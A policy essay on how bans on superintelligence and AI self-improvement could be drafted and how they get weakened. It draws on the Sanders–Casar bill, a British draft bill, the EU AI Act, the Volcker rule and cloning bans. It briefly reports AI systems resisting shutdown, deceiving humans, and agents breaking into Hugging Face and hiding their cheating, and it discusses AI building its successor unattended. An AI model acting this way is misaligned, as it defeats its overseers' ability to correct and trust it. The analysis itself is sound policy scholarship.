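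| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that fall slightly short | Included if someone can "easily" modify them to qualify | Not mentioned |
| Threat to humanity | Can "plan and execute" its disempowerment | Can "destroy or disempower" it |
| Threat to government | "overthrowing or undermining" it | "overthrowing" it |

Fewer systems meet the later wording's requirements for ability and breadth. A model that equals people at writing, programming, translation and legal research arguably matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, so under the September 3 wording a prosecutor could argue that some products already on sale were superintelligence and that the government had to destroy them. The later wording would cover the same model only if it were better than people in more than half of all domains.

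The sponsors may not have narrowed the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they had not released its full text in early September, so the first summary may have loosely described an unfinished draft. Press accounts of the introduced bill support the later wording on ability. But the Los Angeles Times report also includes the phrase "plan and execute", which the release dropped, so the release doesn't give the definition word for word either. One part of the definition also became broader, since it now covers destroying humanity as well as disempowering it.

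The words about easy modification could matter more than any of these changes. Developers can often add abilities to a finished model cheaply, by training it a little further or connecting it to other software. Without those words, a company could sell a legal model that can cheaply be turned into a banned one. But including them would require the company to test everything a customer might easily turn the model into, and it would need to know whether "easily" means a hundred dollars' worth of work or a million.

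Two documents published on 3 September were also inconsistent. According to the press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the bill would ban systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". According to the summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of such abilities. The documents therefore differ on whether a developer who discovered that a model could resist shutdown would be committing a crime or would have to fix the model.

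Neither version settles which humans a system should be compared with. The Future of Life Institute's statement requires a system to outperform "all humans", whereas the bill's sponsors refer only to "human" performance. If "human" means an average adult, a system might qualify years before it could match the best mathematicians and lawyers. The list of domains is just as important. Suppose a regulator lists ten domains and a model beats people in six, including mathematics, programming and translation. If the regulator merges those three into "formal and linguistic skills", the model beats people in only four of eight domains and is legal.

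### Does the American bill ban self-improvement?

Casar told reporters that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. If so, the bill would in effect ban systems that can modify themselves. But Stan, drawing on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes that ability as a warning sign to watch for.

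The bill would have very different effects depending on whether it bans systems with certain characteristics or only treats those characteristics as warning signs. A ban on every system that can modify its own functions may already cover much of the industry, since the leading models can write and refine their own software, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*. A ban on systems that deceive may be just as broad. Axios reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating. If these characteristics are only warning signs, how far the bill restricts self-improvement depends on what the new department does when it sees one.

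"Modify its own functions" is also a poor description of recursive self-improvement. A model can design and train a successor without changing itself, and its developer could argue in court that the ban therefore doesn't apply. But an email filter that learns from each message its owner marks as spam does modify its own functions, and email providers have used such filters for more than 20 years. A court would probably find it absurd to apply the ban to spam filters, but it might accept the developer's argument, because judges tend to read criminal statutes narrowly when the wording is doubtful.

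Casar's phrase in the release, "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", describes the loop much better. But it still refers to a capacity, so it could cover a model that has never developed any AI. None of the sponsors' descriptions forbids the activity itself in terms that would apply to a company's engineers.

### The British bill

The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped ControlAI draft the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligence. Its definition, which doesn't compare machines with people, covers an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities concerned, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*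 (2026).

Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes an approach that defines superintelligence by its outcomes, which avoids the argument about which domains count. Testers could instead use a simulation to check whether a system could take control of a power grid from its operators, or keep running after officials ordered it off. This is a more definite task than measuring intelligence.

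The definition covers some systems that few people would call superintelligent. A program that was brilliant only at hacking might be able to disable the emergency services' communications and so make the authorities ineffective. The American definition would probably miss such a program, because the program neither beats people in most domains nor threatens all of humanity. ControlAI might be happy to see it banned, since its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, described superintelligence as "AI that can autonomously compromise national security" in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. But a voter who knows the word "superintelligence" from films would be surprised to learn that it included a hacking tool.

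The American bill uses "precursor" to mean a trait of an AI system, but the British bill uses the word differently. Mondaq explains that British precursors are resources or inputs that developers could use to build superintelligence. A warehouse full of chips could be one. The government would monitor and restrict precursors so that they couldn't materially contribute to building superintelligence.

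The British bill would give ministers considerable freedom. Chips, electricity and training data could all contribute to a superintelligence, and all have thousands of other uses. Ministers would have to decide which to restrict and at what quantity, so the limits would presumably be thresholds. The bill's basic definition doesn't mention self-improvement. On a generous reading, an AI agent that does research is an input to the next model, so ministers could restrict it as a precursor. A company would certainly challenge that reading, but it may never have to, because the government has already said the bill is not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

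### Five cases under three rules

The choice of definition decides which everyday practices become illegal. Consider three possible rules:

- **Capability:** no one may build an AI system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains.
- **Activity:** no one may use an AI system to develop an AI system.
- **Input:** no one may use 10^25 or more operations to train an AI system.

Suppose a company trains a new model that is slightly better than its last one and still well below people in most domains. The final training run takes 6 × 10^24 operations, which is under the limit. The work in which AI writes training data or runs trial experiments takes another 5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25.

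| How AI contributed | Would most people say AI built its successor? | Capability rule | Activity rule | Input rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It completed lines of code for engineers | No | Lawful | Forbidden | Lawful |
| It wrote some of the training data | No | Lawful | Forbidden | Forbidden if writing the data counts as training |
| It tuned the settings of the training run | No | Lawful | Forbidden | Forbidden if the trial runs count |
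| Its agents ran experiments, and people approved each one | They would disagree | Lawful | Forbidden | Forbidden if the experiments count |
| It designed and trained the model unattended | Yes | Lawful | Forbidden | Lawful, if it ran no large experiments |

A ban on self-improvement is meant to stop the case in the last row, but only the activity rule does. The capability rule permits it because the new model isn't capable enough yet, and the input rule permits it because the run is too small. If the company doubled the size of the final run, the input rule would forbid all five cases. It would also forbid a model of that size built without any help from AI.

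The activity rule has the opposite fault, since it treats code completion and an AI building its successor unattended as the same offence. It would also cover automated tuning, in which software tries out different settings, such as how strongly a model adjusts after each mistake, and keeps whichever work best. Companies did this long before chatbots existed. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2016, the Google researchers Barret Zoph and Quoc Le went further and trained one neural network to design others. It produced 12,800 designs for a network that recognises small images, and the result was a good image classifier. The rule would cover this work too, because an AI was developing AI.

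The input rule is uncertain because the word "train" is ambiguous. If drafters count only the final run, companies would move as much work as possible into the preparation. If they count everything that led to the model, companies would have to add up years of experiments, many of which also contributed to other models. Either version is workable, but a voter who hears "no training above this limit" can't tell which one is in force.

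### Narrowing the activity rule

A drafter who wants to allow code completion has to add words to the activity rule. One option is to forbid AI from doing "most of the work" of developing a more capable system. Anthropic would already break that rule if work were measured in lines of code, because Claude writes most of them, but not if it were measured by the share of research that Claude leads, which is about a quarter. The statute would have to specify one of these measures, and the companies would produce the data for it.

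Another option is to forbid development "without human approval", as the Beijing scientists proposed. This would allow AI agents to run experiments with approval but not to build a successor unattended, which matches public opinion fairly well. However, an engineer could approve everything without reading it.

European data protection law has the same problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to face important decisions "based solely on automated processing". Companies could try to avoid it by having an employee approve each decision without reviewing it, so European regulators said in guidance that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision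 if a lender relies heavily on it, even when a person formally decides on the loan.

A ban on unattended self-improvement would need similar detail. The engineer who approves a proposed training run would need to understand it, have enough time to examine it and be free to refuse. These conditions are sensible, but each gives inspectors something else to check, and the time requirement would burden the fastest-moving companies most.

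A short activity ban is therefore very wide, and narrowing it makes it longer. This doesn't make a ban more complicated than the alternatives. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a graduated scheme whose definitions section covers at least a dozen terms, including "frontier developer", "large frontier developer" and "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Even a carefully narrowed ban might need fewer defined terms.

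### Are the definitions too vague for criminal penalties?

Twenty years in prison is a severe penalty for breaking a ban whose limits are unclear. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people "must necessarily guess at its meaning". The Supreme Court set out this test in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* in 1926. The reasoning is that people deserve fair warning, and that a vague law lets police and prosecutors choose whom to punish.

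*Johnson v. United States* (2015) seems the most threatening precedent for the Sanders–Casar definition. The Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for repeat offenders if their earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime and then guess how risky it was. The Court distinguished this from the many laws under which a jury assesses the risk of what the defendant actually did.

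A jury deciding whether a system could disempower humanity would also have to imagine events, with less evidence to guide it, because nothing like that has ever happened. The definition based on performance in most domains is somewhat better, because testers can at least compare scores. The 10^25 threshold should survive easily, because a company would know what the rule was even if it might dispute the arithmetic.

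Supporters of the bill have a good precedent of their own in the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes it a crime to restrain trade. Taken literally, that phrase covers almost any contract. When defendants complained that they couldn't tell in advance what was illegal, the Supreme Court upheld the act in *Nash v. United States* (1913). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the law is full of cases in which a person's fate depends on correctly judging a matter of degree. Congress could also limit the penalties to people who knew what they were building, which makes courts more tolerant of unclear wording.

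Supporters of a ban could add that some uncertainty is useful. A developer who doesn't know exactly where superintelligence begins, and who could go to prison for building it, will stop well short of it. For a risk this large, the sponsors may want that. The drawback is that developers of useful systems near the threshold will stop too.

Britain already has a criminal ban that defines its target by effect. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 forbids the supply of any substance capable of producing a psychoactive effect, with exemptions that include alcohol, nicotine and caffeine. Parliament chose this approach because chemists invented new drugs faster than ministers could ban them by name. AI companies might similarly redesign their systems to avoid a technical definition. The government's drug advisers warned that prosecutors would often struggle to prove psychoactivity. Forensic laboratories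 now test whether a substance acts on certain receptors in human cells. There is no equivalent test for an AI system's power to neutralise the authorities, though simulated attacks might eventually provide one.

The objection that a ban would also cover useful systems is strongest against the American pause. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully about "medical breakthroughs". Most specialised scientific models fall below the bill's computing threshold, so work on them could continue. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used about 3 × 10^21 operations, roughly one three-thousandth of the threshold, to train AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But medical researchers also use general-purpose models, and the pause would stop companies from developing better ones until the department was ready.

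### Leaving measurement to a regulator

The usual reply to these difficulties is that a statute can set the aim and let a regulator work out the measurements. The sponsors compare their prison terms to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and nuclear law is a good example of this method. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts the possession of "special nuclear material". It names plutonium and enriched uranium and allows the regulator to add other materials, so Congress didn't have to foresee every one.

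A committee of British MPs recently proposed a similar division of labour for AI. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the government's AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee lists ten weaknesses in current safeguards, the first being the lack of definitions of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds. In the United States, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have the evaluation programme set up by the Secretary of Energy, whose department also oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

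But an AI system's capabilities are harder to measure than uranium enrichment. Competent physicists who measure the same uranium will agree on how enriched it is, while competent evaluators can disagree about what an AI system can do, as the dispute over Anthropic's threshold shows. Giving the question to a regulator doesn't settle it, but a regulator can update the tests every few months, which a legislature can't do.

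American courts have also made delegation riskier. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. An AI department that decided for itself what "most domains" meant could lose in court. The sponsors can reduce this risk if the bill explicitly gives the department authority to define the term, since the Court accepted that Congress may delegate openly.

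If a regulator is in charge of measurement, the prohibition can stay one sentence long and developers get the fair warning that criminal law requires. But a citizen who reads "no one may build superintelligence" would have to consult a technical rule to find out whether a particular system is illegal, just as they would under a graduated limit.

### The machinery behind a one-sentence aim

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The title states the whole aim, but the treaty has to contain far more because the United States and China, which would lead the coalition, don't trust each other to comply.

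The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold, and requires monitoring from 10^22 upwards, so it doesn't rely on testing whether a system is superintelligent. To enforce those limits, countries would have to know where the chips are, so they would register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

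The limit is set at sixteen chips because an unregistered cluster of that size could hardly break the ban. At the speed assumed earlier, it would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, though it could reach the monitoring threshold in 18 days.

Better methods could achieve more within a limit on computing, so the treaty also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. An international body would have to decide which research this covers and check that nobody is doing it. The ban would stop both AI agents and human researchers from looking for more efficient ways to train the agents' successors.

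A single country could manage with less than a treaty needs, because its police can search a company's offices and its courts can make employees testify, whereas treaty inspectors depend on the consent of the governments they inspect. But a national regulator would still need to find the chips, and it would face the same question about research. The only fixed number in the American bill is the threshold that defines the pause, which is ten times higher than the level at which the treaty's drafters thought training had to stop.

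## How are simple bans weakened on the way to becoming law?

Legislators often weaken a ban by adding words to it. The European Union's ban on live facial recognition and the American ban on speculative trading by banks both became law with large exceptions. New York's legislature passed a ban on deploying AI models that carry an unreasonable risk of mass harm, then removed it. Congress never managed to ban human cloning, although hardly anybody defended cloning babies. Graduated limits also lose force before becoming law, and there is no good evidence that bans lose more.

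### Six routes

A rule can lose force in six main ways between proposal and final law. A town council that starts with "no dogs in the park" could weaken its ban in all six.

The council could narrow the definition of "dog" to dogs that weigh over ten kilos. It could add an exception for police dogs. It could also require intent or knowledge, so that owners break the rule only if they knowingly let a dog in, and a park keeper would have to prove that they did.

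The council could also delegate, leaving officials to decide later which parks the rule covers. Opponents who lost the vote can then try again with the officials, while far fewer people are watching. The council could delay the start by three years, which gives opponents time to win an election. Or it could make the rule non-binding and put up a sign asking owners to keep their dogs out.

Some of these changes make a rule better. Almost everyone would want an exception for guide dogs, and a knowledge requirement protects an owner whose dog slips its lead. A change weakens a ban only if it allows something the ban's supporters meant to stop.

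Drafters sometimes tighten a rule instead. In 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to ban AI systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to" distort people's behaviour and harm them. This wording would have required prosecutors to prove that purpose. The European Parliament extended the ban to systems that have this effect, whatever their makers intended, and the final law kept that change.

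### Live facial recognition in Europe

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces, or other features such as their walk, with a database. Campaigners wanted the EU to ban it outright. "There is no human rights compliant way to use remote biometric identification," said an adviser at Amnesty International (2023).

The Commission's draft forbade police to use remote biometric identification live in public places, with three exceptions. In June 2023 the European Parliament removed the exceptions and extended the ban beyond police, prohibiting "the use of ‘real-time’ remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible spaces". Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023), in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, report that the ban won by 335 votes to 235. The centre-right group had wanted to let police use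 the technology to search for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and find wanted criminals.

Parliament could not pass the law alone, because the member states' governments also had to agree. In December 2023 the two sides settled on allowing police use under conditions, as Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* described. The final Article 5 repeats Parliament's sentence and adds "for the purpose of law enforcement". It then allows three uses where they are "strictly necessary":

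- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

The list of crimes, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex II* reprints, includes terrorism and murder but also drug trafficking and environmental crime.

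Limiting the ban to law enforcement may have weakened it as much as the exceptions did, though the exceptions got most of the attention. Parliament's version would have barred a supermarket from scanning its customers' faces to spot known shoplifters. The final version allows this if the supermarket acts on its own behalf and complies with data protection law and the rules for "high-risk" AI systems.

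The word "real-time" narrows the ban further. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, do not bind the courts but give the example of a concert. Software that identifies everybody at the entrance works in real time, so the ban covers it. If the police film the entrance and run the same software on the recording after an incident, the ban doesn't apply. In general, the ban no longer applies if the delay is long enough that the person has probably left the place.

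Parliament wanted police to get a judge's permission before searching recorded footage, and to search only when investigating a serious crime that had already happened. The final law lets police ask for permission up to 48 hours after the search, and they don't need permission to identify a suspect for the first time.

Analysts disagree about how much of the ban is left. Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas argue in Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) that the exceptions are vague and could lead to a dangerous expansion of the technology. They point out that none of the 16 listed crimes has a common European definition, so the same police operation could be lawful in one country and banned in another. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the exceptions as narrow. Police need prior authorisation from a judge or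 an independent authority for each use, except in emergencies, and two trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Both are plausible because the exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law to use them. Without such a law, police may not use live facial recognition in public at all, which is close to what Parliament wanted for them. If a country adopts every exception, its police can use the technology for all the permitted purposes, as long as they get permission.

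The other routes weakened a smaller ban in the same law. Parliament voted to forbid AI that infers people's emotions in policing, border control, workplaces and schools. The final ban covers only workplaces and schools, and it exempts systems for medical or safety purposes. According to the European Commission's guidance, a call centre may use the technology to track its customers' anger but not its employees'.

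### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models) "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the National Law Review. The model had to contribute to the harm either by helping somebody make or use a weapon of mass destruction or by committing what would be a serious crime "with no meaningful human intervention".

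This prohibition was looser than "no AI may build its successor" because it depended on an assessment of risk. The legislature also didn't define "unreasonable", and A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* noted that regulators or courts would have to decide what the word meant.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it in the new year. The timing caused some confusion, and in January the law firm Orrick (2026) still listed the ban on deployment among the act's contents. The amendments then removed the ban and replaced most of the text with requirements modelled on a Californian law, SB 53.

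Under the final version, developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new model. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists what the report must contain, including the model's intended uses and a summary of the developer's risk assessment. Developers can redact the report to protect trade secrets if they justify the redactions.

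The act as passed would have made it illegal for a developer to deploy a new model after concluding that it carried an unreasonable risk of helping someone kill hundreds of people. The amended act lets the developer deploy the model after publishing a summary of the assessment, unless this is ruled out by a framework that the developer itself writes.

The amendments also weakened the act in other ways. It was originally due to take effect 90 days after the governor signed it, but the amendments moved the start to January 2027. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Delegation might strengthen the act here rather than weaken it, because the amendments created an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can adopt further rules, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains.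 New York also kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* contrasts this with California, where developers generally have 15 days.

### The Volcker rule

After the 2008 financial crisis, Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed that banks with government-insured deposits should stop speculating with their own money (proprietary trading). In January 2009 the idea took up one paragraph, according to Onaran's *Volcker Rule*. RealClearMarkets' *Volcker Rule* (2011) reports that Volcker explained it to the president in a three-page letter, Congress enacted it in ten pages in 2010, and regulators proposed a 298-page version in 2011, with more than 1,300 questions for the public. The final rule of December 2013 was 71 pages long and had an 892-page explanation, according to Fortune's *The Volcker Rule complexity trumps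 common sense* (2013).

The wording of the ban hardly changed. Under the statute, a bank "shall not" engage in proprietary trading, and under the 2013 rule it "may not". Almost all the remaining text defines proprietary trading or sets out when banks may do it.

Fortune's *Bankers quit whining about the Volcker Rule* (2011) explained that most of the difficulty comes from trades that banks make for their customers. A bank that acts as a dealer buys shares before it has a buyer, so that it can sell them when a customer asks. On the day, this looks identical to buying shares in the hope that the price will rise. Congress allowed dealing as long as it was designed not to exceed the "reasonably expected near term demands" of customers, so a trade's legality depends partly on a forecast of customer demand and on the bank's reason for making the trade.

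A ban on AI self-improvement would have the same problem. A developer's agents might run the same experiment either to test whether a model is safe or to improve the next one, and an inspector who saw only the experiment couldn't tell which.

Volcker disliked the result. "I'd love to see a four-page bill that bans proprietary trading," he said in an interview that Time quoted. He wanted the bank's board and chief executive to be responsible for obeying it and strong regulators to enforce its spirit. He blamed the complexity on lobbying by the financial industry, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Paul Volcker says Volcker rule too complicated*. Congress had left plenty of room for lobbying by giving regulators only a general direction, and the regulators received about 18,000 comments, as American Banker's *Keep the Volcker Rule simple* noted.

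But a long rule isn't necessarily weak. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley closed or spun off their main proprietary trading desks before regulators had finished writing the rule. Regulators also tightened the exception for hedges, which are trades meant to offset other risks, after JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades it had described as hedges. The final rule allowed a hedge only if it reduced specific risks that the bank could identify.

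Two changes unrelated to defining a trade did weaken the ban. During the final negotiations in 2010, Congress let banks invest up to 3% of their core capital in hedge funds and private equity funds, which Volcker had wanted them to stay out of. Banks also didn't have to comply with the trading ban until July 2015, five years after Congress passed it.

### Human cloning

In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Gallup found in May 2001 that 88% of Americans considered cloning humans morally wrong, but Congress has never passed a ban on it.

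"Ban human cloning" could mean a ban on reproductive cloning alone or on research cloning as well. Reproductive cloning would produce a baby. Research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, produces an embryo that scientists take cells from and never implant in a womb.

In 2001 Dave Weldon, a Republican congressman, proposed banning human cloning both for research and for starting a pregnancy. His bill forbade creating a cloned human organism "at any stage of development", which included an embryo of a few cells. Jim Greenwood, another Republican, proposed forbidding cloning only when somebody intended to start a pregnancy. The House of Representatives rejected Greenwood's proposal, which would have allowed cloning for research, by 249 to 178 and then passed Weldon's bill by 265 to 162, according to *Congress shuts door on cloning, but don’t lock it just yet*.

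The Senate couldn't agree on a cloning ban. By 2003 it had two bills before it (Congressional Research Service, 2004). Sam Brownback's bill banned cloning for both reproduction and research, while Orrin Hatch's banned only reproductive cloning. Hatch's bill defined "human cloning" as implanting a cloned embryo in a womb, so both senators could say they were banning human cloning.

The President's Council on Bioethics also agreed on reproductive cloning but split over research cloning. According to NIH, the government's medical research agency, the council's members unanimously recommended a permanent ban on reproductive cloning. On research cloning, ten wanted a four-year moratorium and seven wanted to let it continue under regulation.

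Opponents of reproductive cloning failed to pass the ban they all supported because each side thought the other's bill was worse than no law. People who believe that an embryo is a person saw Hatch's bill as allowing scientists to create people and making it a crime to let them be born. Patients hoping for a cure thought Weldon's bill would imprison the researchers looking for one.

The same split had already blocked a ban in 1998, when only 42 senators voted to end debate on a Republican bill, 18 short of the 60 needed, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*. The Center for Public Integrity's *In Congress a cloning stalemate* counted about 44 bills on cloning since 1997. The House passed two of them, but the Senate passed neither.

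At the United Nations, disagreement over which kinds of cloning to ban turned a proposed treaty into a non-binding declaration. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, but the United States and others insisted that it also cover cloning for research. In 2005 the General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a declaration that asks governments to prohibit cloning where it is incompatible with human dignity. Governments that wanted to allow research cloning could conclude that it was compatible.

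Britain banned reproductive cloning in about two weeks. The Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". The Act defined the offence in one sentence, and Parliament added no exceptions. British law already allowed embryo research under licence, so Parliament could pass the ban without deciding whether to allow that research.

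A ban on AI self-improvement could split its supporters in much the same way. Few people want to defend letting an AI build its successor unsupervised, but a great many, including most of the industry's engineers, would defend using AI for research. If some of a bill's supporters insist on covering both and others refuse, each group can block the other, and even unsupervised self-improvement stays legal.

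### California's graduated bills

SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was mostly a graduated limit. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or of similar ability. Their developers would have had to test them for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft and be able to shut them down. The bill would also have prohibited developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

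Legislators amended the bill repeatedly over the next six months. They restricted it to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and removed both a planned state agency and the perjury penalty for developers who made false statements to it. The bill originally required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't cause critical harm, but the final version required "reasonable care", a more familiar and less demanding standard. Legislators also moved the prohibition from the start of training to the use or release of the finished model. This change matters a great deal for self-improvement, because one AI would build another during training.

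Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by cost and size, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and warned that it could give the public a false sense of security.

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law a year later. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down, or prohibit them from releasing a model because it is too risky. An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

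SB 53 has one provision that bears directly on self-improvement, which requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. A regulator could therefore learn that a company's models were building their successors before those successors went on sale, but would have no power under the law to stop it.

### Do bans lose more than graduated limits?

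New York passed a prohibition and California started with a mostly graduated scheme, but the two states ended up with very similar laws. New York's amended act was modelled on California's, so the two cases aren't independent evidence that the form of a rule matters less than how hard the industry fights it and what the governor will sign.

The EU's AI Act allows a somewhat better comparison, because it contains both bans and graduated requirements, and the same institutions negotiated them. The bans have applied since February 2025. In 2026 the EU postponed most of the graduated requirements for high-risk systems by a year or more and added two bans. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out the reasons for these changes. One likely reason the bans did better, at least on timing, is that a company can obey a ban by doing nothing, whereas the high-risk rules require technical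 standards that European committees had not finished writing. However, the bans had already lost much of their scope in 2023, so there was less left to object to.

A handful of cases like these can't settle whether bans lose more, even if counted carefully, because they are famous largely for what happened to them. People write articles about a rule that grew from three pages to 963, but few about Britain's cloning act, which passed Parliament almost unchanged. A list of well-known bans will therefore include too many dramatic failures.

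It is also unclear how to measure how much a proposal has been weakened. On a scale from 0 (no restriction) to 10 (a complete ban), a ban that starts at 10 and ends at 5 loses more points than a graduated limit that starts at 6 and ends at 3, but still produces the stricter law. The EU's facial recognition rule is also hard to place on such a scale because it is much stricter in some countries than in others.

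Bans and graduated limits also differ in subject. Campaigners tend to ask for a ban when they consider something unacceptable, and opponents often fight hardest on these subjects. If bans lose more than graduated limits do, the cause might be opposition that a graduated limit on the same subject would also face.

A proper study would start with every bill of both kinds introduced in several legislatures over a decade, including forgotten ones. Researchers who didn't know what had happened to each bill would rate how strict it was when introduced, and others would rate the final text. I know of no such study for technology law.

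### The case for asking for a ban anyway

Campaigners who expect to lose something in negotiations have a reason to ask for more than they need. The facial recognition case offers some support for this tactic. Parliament didn't get its ban, but the final law is stricter than the Commission's original draft in several respects. The draft let police use the technology to look for suspects in 32 kinds of crime, provided the crime carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The final law cut the list to 16 kinds and raised the threshold to four years. It also added a requirement that police assess how the technology could affect fundamental rights before they use it, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. Negotiators might have added these limits without Parliament's vote, but the majority for a total ban gave Parliament's negotiators something to trade.

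Social scientists have studied whether radical groups help or hurt moderate ones in the same movement, an influence they call the radical flank effect. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), the sociologist Herbert Haines traced donations to American civil rights organisations and found that outside donors gave far more to moderate groups as militant ones became prominent in the 1960s. Haines concluded that the militants had made the moderates more acceptable to support.

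Experiments suggest that radicals can increase support for moderates in the same movement, depending on what the radicals do. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022), in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, described a movement with two groups to 2,772 Americans. They varied the second group's tactics and demands while keeping the moderate group the same. Radical tactics such as property destruction increased support for the moderates, who looked more reasonable by comparison, but radical demands did not. Campaigners for an AI ban mostly combine a radical demand with ordinary tactics such as petitions and lobbying, so the experiments give them little reason to expect that their campaign will make moderate limits more popular.

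A demand may still change what people discuss. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman analysed about 42,000 news articles on climate change in *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse* (2019). McKibben had called on universities and other institutions to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. As his campaign spread, less radical ideas such as a carbon tax became more prominent in the debate. But news coverage can't show whether this would have happened without him.

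If findings from negotiation research carry over to politics, asking for a ban will help win safety standards only when the same campaigners then settle for the standards. In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 17% agreed. When the researchers first asked other students for two years of weekly volunteering, everyone refused, but half then agreed to the zoo trip. A second experiment found that this worked only if the same person made both requests, apparently because people felt they should repay a concession.

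American politics in 2026 loosely fits the radical flank idea. Sanders and Casar proposed their ban in September, and by the end of November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both proposing graduated limits. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, which would have put pressure on the companies even without a proposed ban.

Asking for too much can backfire, as it did with the cloning bills. It only helps if the people who ask will eventually accept less, and many of Weldon's supporters would not. Campaigners can also settle for too little, such as the House's nuclear freeze resolution, which did not bring about a freeze.

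### Weakening "no AI may build its successor"

A law has to bind somebody who can be punished, so a drafter would first turn the slogan into "no developer may let an AI system build its successor". This change doesn't weaken the ban. Suppose a developer has AI agents that can design experiments, run them and train new models. On most readings, its engineers may build the next model and let AI complete lines of their code, but the agents may not build it by themselves. Suppose legislators then make the following changes, each on top of the ones before.

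The drafters begin by defining a successor as a model at least 20% more capable than the system that built it, according to an official index. A developer can then let its agents build a model 15% more capable without human involvement. That model can build another 15% more capable than itself. After five rounds, the developer has a model twice as capable as the original (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01), and every step was lawful. Measuring each model against the first one would prevent this.

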